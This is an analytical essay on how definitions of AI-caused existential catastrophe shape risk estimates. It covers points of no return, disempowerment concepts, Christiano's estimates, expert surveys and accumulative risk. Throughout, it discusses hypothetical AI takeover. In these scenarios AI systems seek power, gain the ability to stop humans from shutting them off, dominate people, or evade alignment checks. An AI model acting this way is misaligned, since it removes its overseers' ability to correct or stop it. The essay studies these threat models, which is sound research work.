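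Ord's version is stricter than Kokotajlo's. It concerns what humanity can do, whereas Kokotajlo's concerns what one group can do. The asteroid in Ord's example is also on course to hit, while Kokotajlo's definition doesn't require that the disaster would otherwise happen.

### A formal version

Kokotajlo did not give a formula. The reconstruction below is not his, but it makes the difference easier to see. Take a particular group at time *t*. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability of an existential catastrophe if the group does nothing more about AI risk, and let *q*(*t*) be the lowest probability it could achieve with the options it still has. The largest cut in risk the group can still make is then

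*R*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)

The group passes its point of no return when *R*(*t*) falls below some small threshold and stays there.

Ord's figures suggest how large *R* was for humanity as a whole in 2020. He put existential risk from all causes this century at about one in three if people mostly kept ignoring it. He thought humanity could remove nearly all of that risk if it made a serious effort, so *R* was about 33 percentage points. His own estimate of the risk was one in six because he expected people to do about half of what they could. A small group of researchers has fewer options than humanity, so its *R* would be much smaller and would usually reach the threshold sooner.

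The table shows four situations with invented numbers, seen from the position of a group of independent researchers. The threshold is 1 percentage point.

| Situation | Risk if the group does nothing more | Lowest risk it can achieve | *R* | Past the point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are still open to advice about safety | 30% | 10% | 20 points | No |
| A government runs all AI development carefully and ignores outsiders | 8% | 7.5% | 0.5 points | Yes |
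| Researchers have solved alignment and every developer uses the solution | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | Yes |
| Developers are about to release misaligned superhuman AIs and nobody can stop them | 95% | 94.6% | 0.4 points | Yes |

The group has passed the point of no return in three of these situations, but only the misaligned release resembles what Kokotajlo was worried about. Outsiders can do almost nothing when the government ignores them, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is still 92 per cent. When researchers have solved alignment, *R* is close to zero because there is hardly any risk left to remove.

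Asteroids are a real example. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. But astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and have calculated that none will hit the Earth in the next century. From Ord's figures, the chance of such an impact in that time is at most about 1 in 150 million. No programme could reduce the probability of extinction from these asteroids by more than that, so *R* is tiny, yet nobody would conclude that humanity is doomed.

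To pick out disasters, the definition must therefore also require the remaining risk, *q*(*t*), to be high. A high enough remaining risk guarantees that the group has little power to reduce it. Since *p*(*t*) cannot exceed 100 per cent, a group whose best option leaves a 99 per cent risk can't cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point. The reverse doesn't hold, because a group can be powerless when catastrophe is unlikely. Ord's definition requires humanity to have lost its potential, while Kokotajlo's opening definition requires only that a group has lost its power to help.

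The 1-percentage-point threshold matters too. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives in expectation. Researchers the government ignored might reasonably keep working, even though they had passed a point of no return by that standard.

### Whether an earlier date lowers the standard

The missing condition matters little for Kokotajlo's purpose. Someone choosing a career needs to know when work on AI risk will stop helping, whether because other people have solved the problem or because they have made it hopeless. His examples also show that he was thinking of the hopeless case. He says of the confined superhuman AI that "it's already game over", and the disaster that follows is the same conquest of the world that people already feared.

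The main defence of the "point of no return" against the charge of dilution is that it gives an earlier date to a catastrophe that other people had already defined. A doctor who says that a tumour became inoperable in March has not changed what it means to die of cancer. The concept does draw attention to more routes to catastrophe, since propaganda or political opposition can make it unavoidable, but the outcome is no milder.

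The defence works less well for the post's title, which uses "AI takeover" for the day people lose the ability to help. A reader could easily mistake a forecast of that day for a forecast of a takeover. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that risk reducers will pass the point of no return by 2030, and thinks catastrophe would then follow in 60 per cent of cases. The chance of a catastrophe that becomes unpreventable in this way is 12 per cent. Reading the 20 per cent as the chance of catastrophe would include the other 8 per cent, in which people lose their influence but things turn out well anyway. Those cases lack what made the original ones grave, so that reading would dilute the concept even though Kokotajlo's examples don't.

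### Soft and hard points of no return

A point of no return requires *R*(*t*) to stay low. In two of Kokotajlo's examples, politics keeps people from acting, either because money creates opposition to slowing AI down or because propaganda prevents anyone from taking the danger seriously. But political obstacles often look permanent and then disappear, so *R*(*t*) could rise again in these cases.

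Gabriel Alfour, an advocate of pausing AI development, distinguished two points of no return in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025). The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could turn them off but will not want to, perhaps because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or people's romantic relationships. Alfour thought the soft point would probably come first and would be about as hard to reverse.

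One commenter thought we had clearly passed the soft point already. Another replied with the example of GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying customers because people liked it. The example shows that users' attachment to a model can lead a company to reverse a shutdown, but not that anyone had lost the ability to shut the model down, since OpenAI had just done so.

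The same commenter put the real point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge can no longer discover that an AI is misaligned, or act on the discovery. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, this happens in one ending when the developers clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion. But if nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the commenter added, the point would have come earlier, when the developers decided to use too little computing power to check its alignment. Tracing a disaster back to the last decision that could have prevented it tends to move the date in this way, because an earlier decision often caused the last one to go wrong.

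A commenter also objected to Alfour's claim that people pass the soft point when there is not enough geopolitical will left to turn the systems off. The commenter observed that political will comes and goes, so it is unclear why a lack of it should count as a point of no return.

Alfour blamed his own wording. He meant a time when AI interests have captured everything so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains, not one when nobody happens to want regulation. This reply restores the irreversibility but makes the claim much stronger. Governments that are merely uninterested in regulating AI may behave for years in the same way as governments that can no longer decide to regulate it.

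The two also disagreed about how much political will had already been lost. Alfour thought that a single G20 country could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, but that this was no longer conceivable. The commenter could easily imagine it. Xi Jinping might order a secret study, then demand international negotiations and threaten nuclear war. In a democracy, mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, though four years between elections is a long time at the current pace of AI development. The leaders of a coup might also freeze AI development. The commenter admitted that none of these scenarios was pleasant, and that a ban might still fail to stop a small group from building superintelligence in secret.

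The soft point is irreversible if political will stays absent until the AI systems can defend themselves, even if it returns later. Suppose political will is absent today and has a 20 per cent chance of returning in any given year. The chance that it returns in time is about 67 per cent if the hard point is five years away, but only 36 per cent if the hard point is two years away. A person who claims that we have passed the soft point therefore needs a view about how fast AI is advancing as well as about politics.

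Neither Ord nor Kokotajlo seems to think it is too late for political action. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argued that superintelligence could be banned and that the United States and China could agree to a treaty on it. Kokotajlo now recommends *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy for delaying superintelligence, and according to Lawfare he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

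## 2021 to 2024: kinds and degrees of lost control, and their effect on risk estimates

### Carlsmith's threshold and graded control

Kokotajlo had asked when people lose the power to prevent a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered how much power people would have to lose for the loss itself to be a catastrophe. He broke the danger into a chain of steps and gave each a probability. He set the threshold in the step where AI systems seek power their designers never meant them to have, and together gain so much that they permanently disempower roughly all of humanity.

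This bar is high enough to exclude AI systems that ran one country while its neighbours stayed free, or that ran the whole world for ten years until people took it back. But Carlsmith counted the combined power of all AI systems, so no single system needed a decisive strategic advantage. His definition therefore allowed more routes to catastrophe without accepting a milder outcome.

Carlsmith also estimated, as a further step, a 95 per cent probability that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In a review of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, report his overall estimate as more than 10 per cent by 2070. Their own definition of catastrophic risk is looser than his threshold because it includes threats to human autonomy, which people can lose partially and temporarily, as well as threats to human existence and potential.

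The alternative to a threshold is graded control, which treats human control over the future as a matter of degree, so that any fall in the human share counts as some loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that people permanently lose all control, a 30 per cent chance that they permanently lose three-tenths of it, and a 60 per cent chance that they lose none. The chance of crossing Carlsmith's threshold is 10 per cent. The expected loss of control is 10 per cent plus three-tenths of 30 per cent, or 19 per cent. The chance of losing at least some control is 40 per cent.

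All three numbers correctly describe the same forecaster's beliefs. Calling the 40 per cent a risk of catastrophe would dilute the concept, because three-quarters of it comes from futures in which people keep most of their control. Carlsmith's 95 per cent doesn't apply to those futures, since he gave it for total disempowerment. The 19 per cent is more defensible, but it depends on the assumption that losing three-tenths of control is three-tenths as bad as losing all of it. A small loss might do almost no harm, or it might be nearly as bad as a total loss if it included control of the armed forces.

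### Bales's three senses of disempowerment

A share of control also doesn't specify what people have lost control of. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished three senses in which AI could disempower people.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, where having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Having power over people can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach is trying to help them. Some philosophers think the ability to control people illegitimately is domination even if nobody uses it. Bales thought that AI systems in charge of crucial military and economic systems would probably dominate people in that sense, so he focused on whether they would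 use the power. The distinction matters for dilution because people whom an AI could control but never does might live exactly as they please.

Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of the influence humanity would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. Any human influence counts, whether exercised through democratic consultation or on one person's whim.

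Bales used these distinctions to argue that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power. But the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, and this is power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and can do much more than before, and the patients can do more too. To conclude that humans would lose power, we need a further reason to think that AI systems would acquire or use their abilities at people's expense.

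### What each sense requires of AI

Bales assumed that AI systems would gain great power and not care about human flourishing, then worked out what else would have to be true.

| Sense | What people lose | What AI systems would need |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | The strength to control people, something to gain from doing so, and better results from force than from trade |
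| Incapacitation | The ability to build a flourishing life | Goals of very large scope, and the means to repress people or take the resources they live on |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over civilisation's course | Goals of very large scope, and enough power to direct most of what civilisation does |

An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. Weak systems couldn't get such power, and very strong ones might not want it, because they could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear from people. These motives could therefore lead to domination only if the systems' abilities were in between, in what Bales called the Goldilocks zone. This zone may not exist, since any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them. If it does exist, AI that improves continuously should pass through it at some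 point.

For an AI to choose force, force also has to work better than trade. Nations often prefer trade to war because war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. People attacked by an AI system would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and in a multipolar world they might find allies among the other systems, so an AI might do better by paying people to work for it. It is harder to say whether those people would be free of domination. On one view, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit, so an AI that hired people for its own ends would still dominate them. On another view, it isn't domination if the person benefits, even if that wasn't the holder's aim.

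Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on the scope of the systems' goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal, such as giving advice on one trade within the next minute, needs few resources and has no reason to influence who runs the world. One with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might take everything it could, including what people need to live. It could do this even if it needed nothing from people and they posed no threat to it, so the argument doesn't rely on a Goldilocks zone.

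Bales concluded that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The argument for disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are right to expect systems with unbounded goals that are far more capable than people, but notably weaker without those assumptions. Bales considered the matter unsettled and leaned towards scepticism.

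His conclusion covers only takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power. Early in the paper he mentioned that a world full of AI might become too complicated for people to understand or steer, which he said would also be a kind of disempowerment, but he set this aside to concentrate on takeover. He also noted that many systems with modest goals might together use up what people need without any of them aiming to, but said that interactions among many systems would need a separate paper. Both possibilities are close to what later writers would call gradual disempowerment, so his doubts about takeover don't automatically apply to those writers' arguments.

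### A falling share without disempowerment

A fall in the human share need not amount to any of the three. Suppose that over 30 years, AI systems go from doing none of a country's work to doing 90 per cent of it. Voters still decide what the systems may do and can have them replaced, and people live at least as well as before. In this case no AI has power over anyone, people can still build good lives, and they still decide where the country is going. Critics made a similar point in 2025 by comparing humanity to an aristocracy that loses its privileges.

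If the share is one of influence over civilisation, the answer is less simple, because Bales defined disenfranchisement as the degree to which humanity lacks such influence. In his most extreme example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People's share of the galaxy is then close to zero, although nobody dominates them and they can live as well as they do now. Bales counted this as disenfranchisement but left open whether to call it disempowerment. He thought that would depend partly on whether it was undesirable, which would in turn depend on whether the AI civilisation was morally good and whether morality demands that we devote as many resources as possible to good ends. As with Bostrom's "eudaemonic agents", it also matters what people would otherwise have had,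 since humanity has lost nothing if it would never have left the solar system.

People can also suffer a great deal while the human share stays at 100 per cent. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagined a dictatorship that AI keeps stable, in which one immortal person holds all political power. A human still steers civilisation, so humanity as a species isn't disenfranchised, though the dictator may dominate everyone else. The commenter argued that such a future is not good, but not necessarily damaged beyond repair either, because that depends on one person's psychology. A forecaster who had to classify it as either good or irreparable would have to guess.

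### Christiano's four kinds of bad outcome

The post charts estimates that Christiano published in 2023. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers. He gave a 22 per cent chance that AI takes over, a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

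The three events overlap. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he divided the probability of the deaths into 11 percentage points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people are still alive after ten years |
|---|---|---|
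| AI takes over | 11% | 11% |
| AI does not take over | 9% | 15% (the future is irreversibly damaged in some other way) |

Christiano's estimate of the chance of doom is 20 per cent if doom means that most people die, 22 per cent if it means that AI takes over, 31 per cent if either counts, and 46 per cent if any of the four outcomes counts. He gave all these estimates at the same time, so neither new evidence nor a different group of respondents can explain the differences. They are therefore unusually clear evidence that risk estimates depend on how doom is defined.

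These estimates don't show that the widest definition is diluted. A critic would suspect the 15 points in the last cell, because they involve neither a takeover nor mass death. But Christiano required the damage to be irreversible, so these futures meet the permanence condition in Bostrom's definition. He did not say how large the damage had to be. Permanent dystopias would count as existential catastrophes, but futures that are permanently a little worse than they might have been would not, and the single figure of 15 per cent doesn't separate the two.

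Changing the assumed conditions can move an estimate as much as changing the definition. Christiano's 22 per cent estimate for takeover consisted of 15 points for AI systems that people build and 7 for smarter systems that those AIs build later. In the discussion of his estimates, he said that the 15 per cent would rise to about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover. He thought "no effort" too vague to mean much, but the number more than tripled without any change in what he counted as a takeover. Anyone comparing two forecasts therefore has to check what precautions each forecaster assumed before attributing the difference to definitions.

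He warned that his estimates had half a significant figure of precision, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. The difference between 20 and 22 per cent is therefore meaningless. Even if his estimates change, the one he put at 46 per cent has to be at least as large as the others because it includes everything they cover.

One kind of estimate cannot be converted into another at a fixed rate. The deaths of most people make up 20 of Christiano's 46 percentage points, or about 43 per cent. A reader of his post reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12 per cent and extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. Extinction would then make up at least three-quarters of Buterin's total. If both men had published only a figure for doom, Christiano would have looked almost four times as worried as Buterin, though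 their figures for mass death are much closer.

### Which catastrophes researchers had in mind in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers to find out which scenarios they had in mind when they worried about existential catastrophe. They sent the survey to 135 researchers, received 75 replies, and published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

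The five named scenarios were the takeover by a single system that most people remember from *Superintelligence*, the "whimper" and the "bang" from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

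The descriptions differ in how severe the outcome must be. In the takeover by a single system, the future contains very little of what we value. In the bang, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In the whimper, they permanently lose *some* influence. The survey was about existential catastrophe, but it now covered partial loss of control too. Respondents were to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened, so they should have considered only whimpers bad enough to qualify. Some might have included any permanent loss of influence, and the answers don't show which respondents did.

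The survey also bears on the suspicion that people widened the concept when its narrower version became harder to defend. Of the respondents, 69 per cent said that they now gave the single-system takeover a lower probability than when they entered the field. This could reflect the pressure critics describe, or it could reflect the survey's format. Respondents were dividing 100 per cent among the scenarios, so a scenario can lose share without becoming less likely. Suppose someone once saw a 5 per cent risk of a single-system takeover and a 5 per cent risk of everything else. If they later raise the risk of everything else to 15 per cent, the takeover's share falls from a half to a quarter, though they still put its risk at 5 per cent. Clarke and his colleagues raised this possibility. The median respondent still gave 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control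 of the future.

The high figure for "other scenarios" shows why a catch-all option is useful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, later asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with no "none of these" option. One critic called this a major flaw. If Clarke and his colleagues had also left out a catch-all, respondents would have had to assign the probability they gave "other scenarios" to catastrophes they did not have in mind.

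Because this survey asked about shares, it doesn't measure the total risk. A companion survey did ask about the total, and a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found that its results were roughly the fourth highest when compared with about 15 earlier estimates. But some of those estimates covered much less. Christiano's was for one type of alignment failure, and another researcher's was for AI that actively works against people. A survey about all existential risk from AI could produce higher estimates than these even if its respondents were no more worried.

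### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Early expert surveys had looser wording. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander recalls that Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014 about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Specialists in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put it at around 20 per cent, and technical researchers at around 7 per cent. Alexander also writes, mistakenly, that 5 per cent of the experts in a 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that 5 per cent was the probability a typical respondent gave to such an outcome, not the share of respondents who expected it.

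That outcome was worded "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", next to a milder category, "bad", which got 10 per cent. Extinction was only an example, so respondents could include whatever they considered extremely bad. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, it kept a question of this kind but in effect checked it for dilution, adding another question to find out how much of the probability was for extinction or something equally grave. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that respondents might otherwise have had less severe outcomes in mind.

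Each respondent saw one of three versions of the added question. In the broadest, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version limited this outcome to the next 100 years, and the third limited it to cases resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems. Because of the word "similarly", disempowerment counts in all three versions only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction. This threshold is close to Carlsmith's and far from treating control as a matter of degree.

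Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability above 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who saw the broadest version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. From the same question, a newspaper could report either that the typical researcher saw a 1-in-20 chance or that researchers on average saw about a 1-in-6 chance.

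The version about inability to control AI is narrower than the broadest one, because people could also die in a war fought with AI they fully controlled. Nobody can give the narrower version a higher probability without being inconsistent. Yet its median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broadest version. Different people answered each version, so the gap does not show that any individual was inconsistent, and chance may explain some of it. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may also have raised estimates by making it easier to imagine. Widening the concept therefore does not always raise survey estimates, although critics who assume it does are right that the broader outcome cannot logically be less probable.

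All three versions combine extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 5 per cent is for each. They also don't show how respondents understood disempowerment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on a separate survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Someone new to the idea of permanent disempowerment might take it to mean mass unemployment or slavery.

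Organisers of a public event at Harvard later put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to their audience. Before the event, the median answer fell in the range from 40 to 60 per cent and the mean was 50.5 per cent, far above the researchers' 5 per cent. The wording was nearly the same, and other differences probably matter more. The audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk. The organisers had added a parenthesis about AI that develops "unimpeded", and asked people to pick a range instead of writing a number. More than two years had passed, during which AI had become much more capable, so the 5 per cent is best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

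### Sceptics and worried experts over a thousand years

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the same group of people about different outcomes and time horizons. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

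The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the definition was very strict. Either humanity had to go extinct, or annual world output had to fall below 1 trillion dollars or the population below one million, and stay there for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about 100 trillion dollars.

This definition is narrower than Bostrom's. A permanent AI takeover that kept 8 billion people comfortable but powerless would not count, although it would cross Carlsmith's threshold. Christiano gives takeover a 22 per cent probability, half of which is for futures where most people are still alive ten years later, and many of those might not count either. Definitions of catastrophe have therefore not all grown wider since 2014, because this one leaves out most of what Bostrom called flawed realisation.

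At the end, the worried group's median forecast was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups nevertheless thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. This time the worried group gave 40 per cent, double its earlier forecast, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent, 250 times theirs.

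| Question | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 to 1 |
| Wider set of severe harms over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 to 1 |

The researchers changed the time horizon and the outcomes together, so the medians alone can't show how much each change contributed, or that the two sides disagreed only because they used different definitions. The horizon probably mattered a good deal, because the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years while the worried group concentrated theirs before 2100. Several sceptics thought that AI would become very dangerous eventually, but not this century.

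Also, not all of the wider outcomes are existential. If half the world's people died, about 4 billion would remain, and Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed roughly a third to a half of its population. Whether low well-being counts as existential depends on how long it lasts. The researchers reasonably called these outcomes "severe negative effects". A writer who quoted the 30 per cent as the sceptics' estimate of existential risk would dilute the concept.

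Changing the question narrowed the disagreement far more than any evidence seemed likely to. One of the best pieces of evidence the participants could think of was whether, by 2030, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities would find systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By their own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. When the question covered the wider outcomes and longer horizon, the gap between the groups' medians was 10 points. Two people comparing estimates of doom may therefore learn more by first comparing their definitions than by exchanging arguments.

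Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants directly when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. In Bales's terms, this loss of relative influence is almost complete disenfranchisement. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Both dates fall well within the thousand years, yet neither group thought it more likely than not that AI would cause even one of the severe harms in that time. Medians from separate questions don't show what any one person believed, but the typical member of each group seems to have expected humanity to lose its dominant position without suffering these harms. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that not all participants would see displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration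 on AI risk (FRI)* also acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Counting every such displacement as a catastrophe would have made the sceptics appear to expect one, although they had put the risk of extinction or collapse this century at about 1 in 800.

### Asking people where doom begins

None of these surveys tests for dilution directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate the risk under a narrow and a wide definition, keeping the time horizon and the assumptions about precautions the same. The difference between the two estimates would show how much probability the wider definition adds. To find out whether the additional outcomes count as catastrophes, researchers would also have to ask how bad those outcomes are and whether humanity could recover from them.

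*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the EA Forum, asked readers for the mildest scenario they would consider doom. It asked separately how likely AI was to disempower people without killing large numbers of them. One reader objected that most scenarios between prosperity and extinction were unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those with power end up dead. The reply was that the question was about what counts as doom, not what was likely.

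The reply is correct, but the objection still matters for dilution. If powerless people always ended up dead, a forecast of permanent disempowerment would also be a forecast of extinction, so including disempowerment in the definition would not add any milder outcomes. It would only allow a catastrophe to be declared earlier, as a point of no return does. Christiano's estimates imply that he did not think disempowerment always leads to death, at least within ten years, because he expected most people to survive that long in about half of the futures in which AI takes over.

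## 2024 to 2025: accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) described a catastrophe in which many lesser harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, weaken society for years, until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. Unlike most of the scenarios so far, this one need not end with AI systems holding power that people cannot take back.

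### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh calls the familiar view the decisive hypothesis. It holds that existential risk from superintelligence comes from abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or cause an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence told to make paperclips. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and uses their bodies as raw material.

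Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually reduces society's resilience until a triggering event causes "unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions may add up to a significant total.

She wanted to bring together two groups of researchers who had not been addressing each other's arguments. One worried about extinction, and the other about the harm AI was already doing through bias, surveillance and false information. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the harms that worry the second group could add up to an existential catastrophe.

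This motive is relevant to the suspicion that people widened the concept of catastrophe because the narrower version was failing. Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that the decisive hypothesis is false, and she recommends preparing for both kinds of risk. A critic could still complain that she makes lesser problems seem as grave as extinction. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so the complaint is fair only if the harms she does include could not end in irreversible collapse.

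### How small disruptions could add up

Kasirzadeh takes her mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. The mechanism starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effect then spreads through connected systems, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market. These effects cascade, amplifying each other because one AI system builds on another's mistakes, or because a disturbance travels round a loop and grows each time. Finally, the whole system reaches a critical threshold, where one more small disturbance tips it into a different state.

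Some of the loops involve politics. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a simple model shows how a slow decline could end abruptly. Suppose each system that fails makes *r* others fail on average. If *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *r*) failures, including the first.

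| Further failures caused by each failure (*r*) | Expected total from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Limited only by the number of systems |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three failures, while the smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. A society could therefore become much more fragile for years without having noticeably worse accidents.

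But the model only counts failures, not whether anyone can repair the damage. One of Kasirzadeh's examples of a cascade is a power station failure that spreads through a grid, for which she cites a study of the major blackouts of 2003. The North American blackout cut off about 50 million people, most of whom had electricity again within a couple of days. She also compares a system crossing its threshold to a glass that shatters under pressure. Unlike a shattered glass, however, a grid can work again once engineers restart it.

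### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, in this story, AI assistants help run homes and cities. Personalized propaganda and convincing fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

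Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and because corporations resist the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots begin. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another, so efforts to restore order fail. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

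Kasirzadeh's story resembles Christiano's "bang", but in Christiano's the damage is permanent because influence-seeking AI systems remain in control. Her story doesn't require any AI to seek power, so she has to explain the permanence another way.

Her definition of the outcome is as strict as the older ones. A collapse from which humanity never recovers would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's classification, or as extinction if everyone died. The accumulative hypothesis therefore adds a route to catastrophe without widening the definition to include milder outcomes. But the story ends before an unrecoverable collapse, when recovery is "extremely challenging" and there is a "potential for irreversible collapse", so it describes a severe global crisis that might or might not become existential.

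### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly spread globally. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

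This shows that disruption can spread, but not that it would last. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the following year. Vaccines and the research behind them spread through the same connections as the virus.

Interconnection could still make recovery harder. When a civilisation collapsed in the past, others survived elsewhere and could preserve its knowledge or resettle its land. If every region collapsed at once, no surviving civilisation could do this. Kasirzadeh doesn't make this argument, though it would strengthen her reply.

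Even if every region collapsed, a permanent collapse would be likely only if something stopped all of them from rebuilding. Suppose there are ten regions, each with only a 30 per cent chance of ever rebuilding. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one rebuilds is about 97 per cent, and that region could then help the others. The lack of easily reached coal and oil in Bostrom's 2002 example is an obstacle that could stop all ten, unlike the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story.

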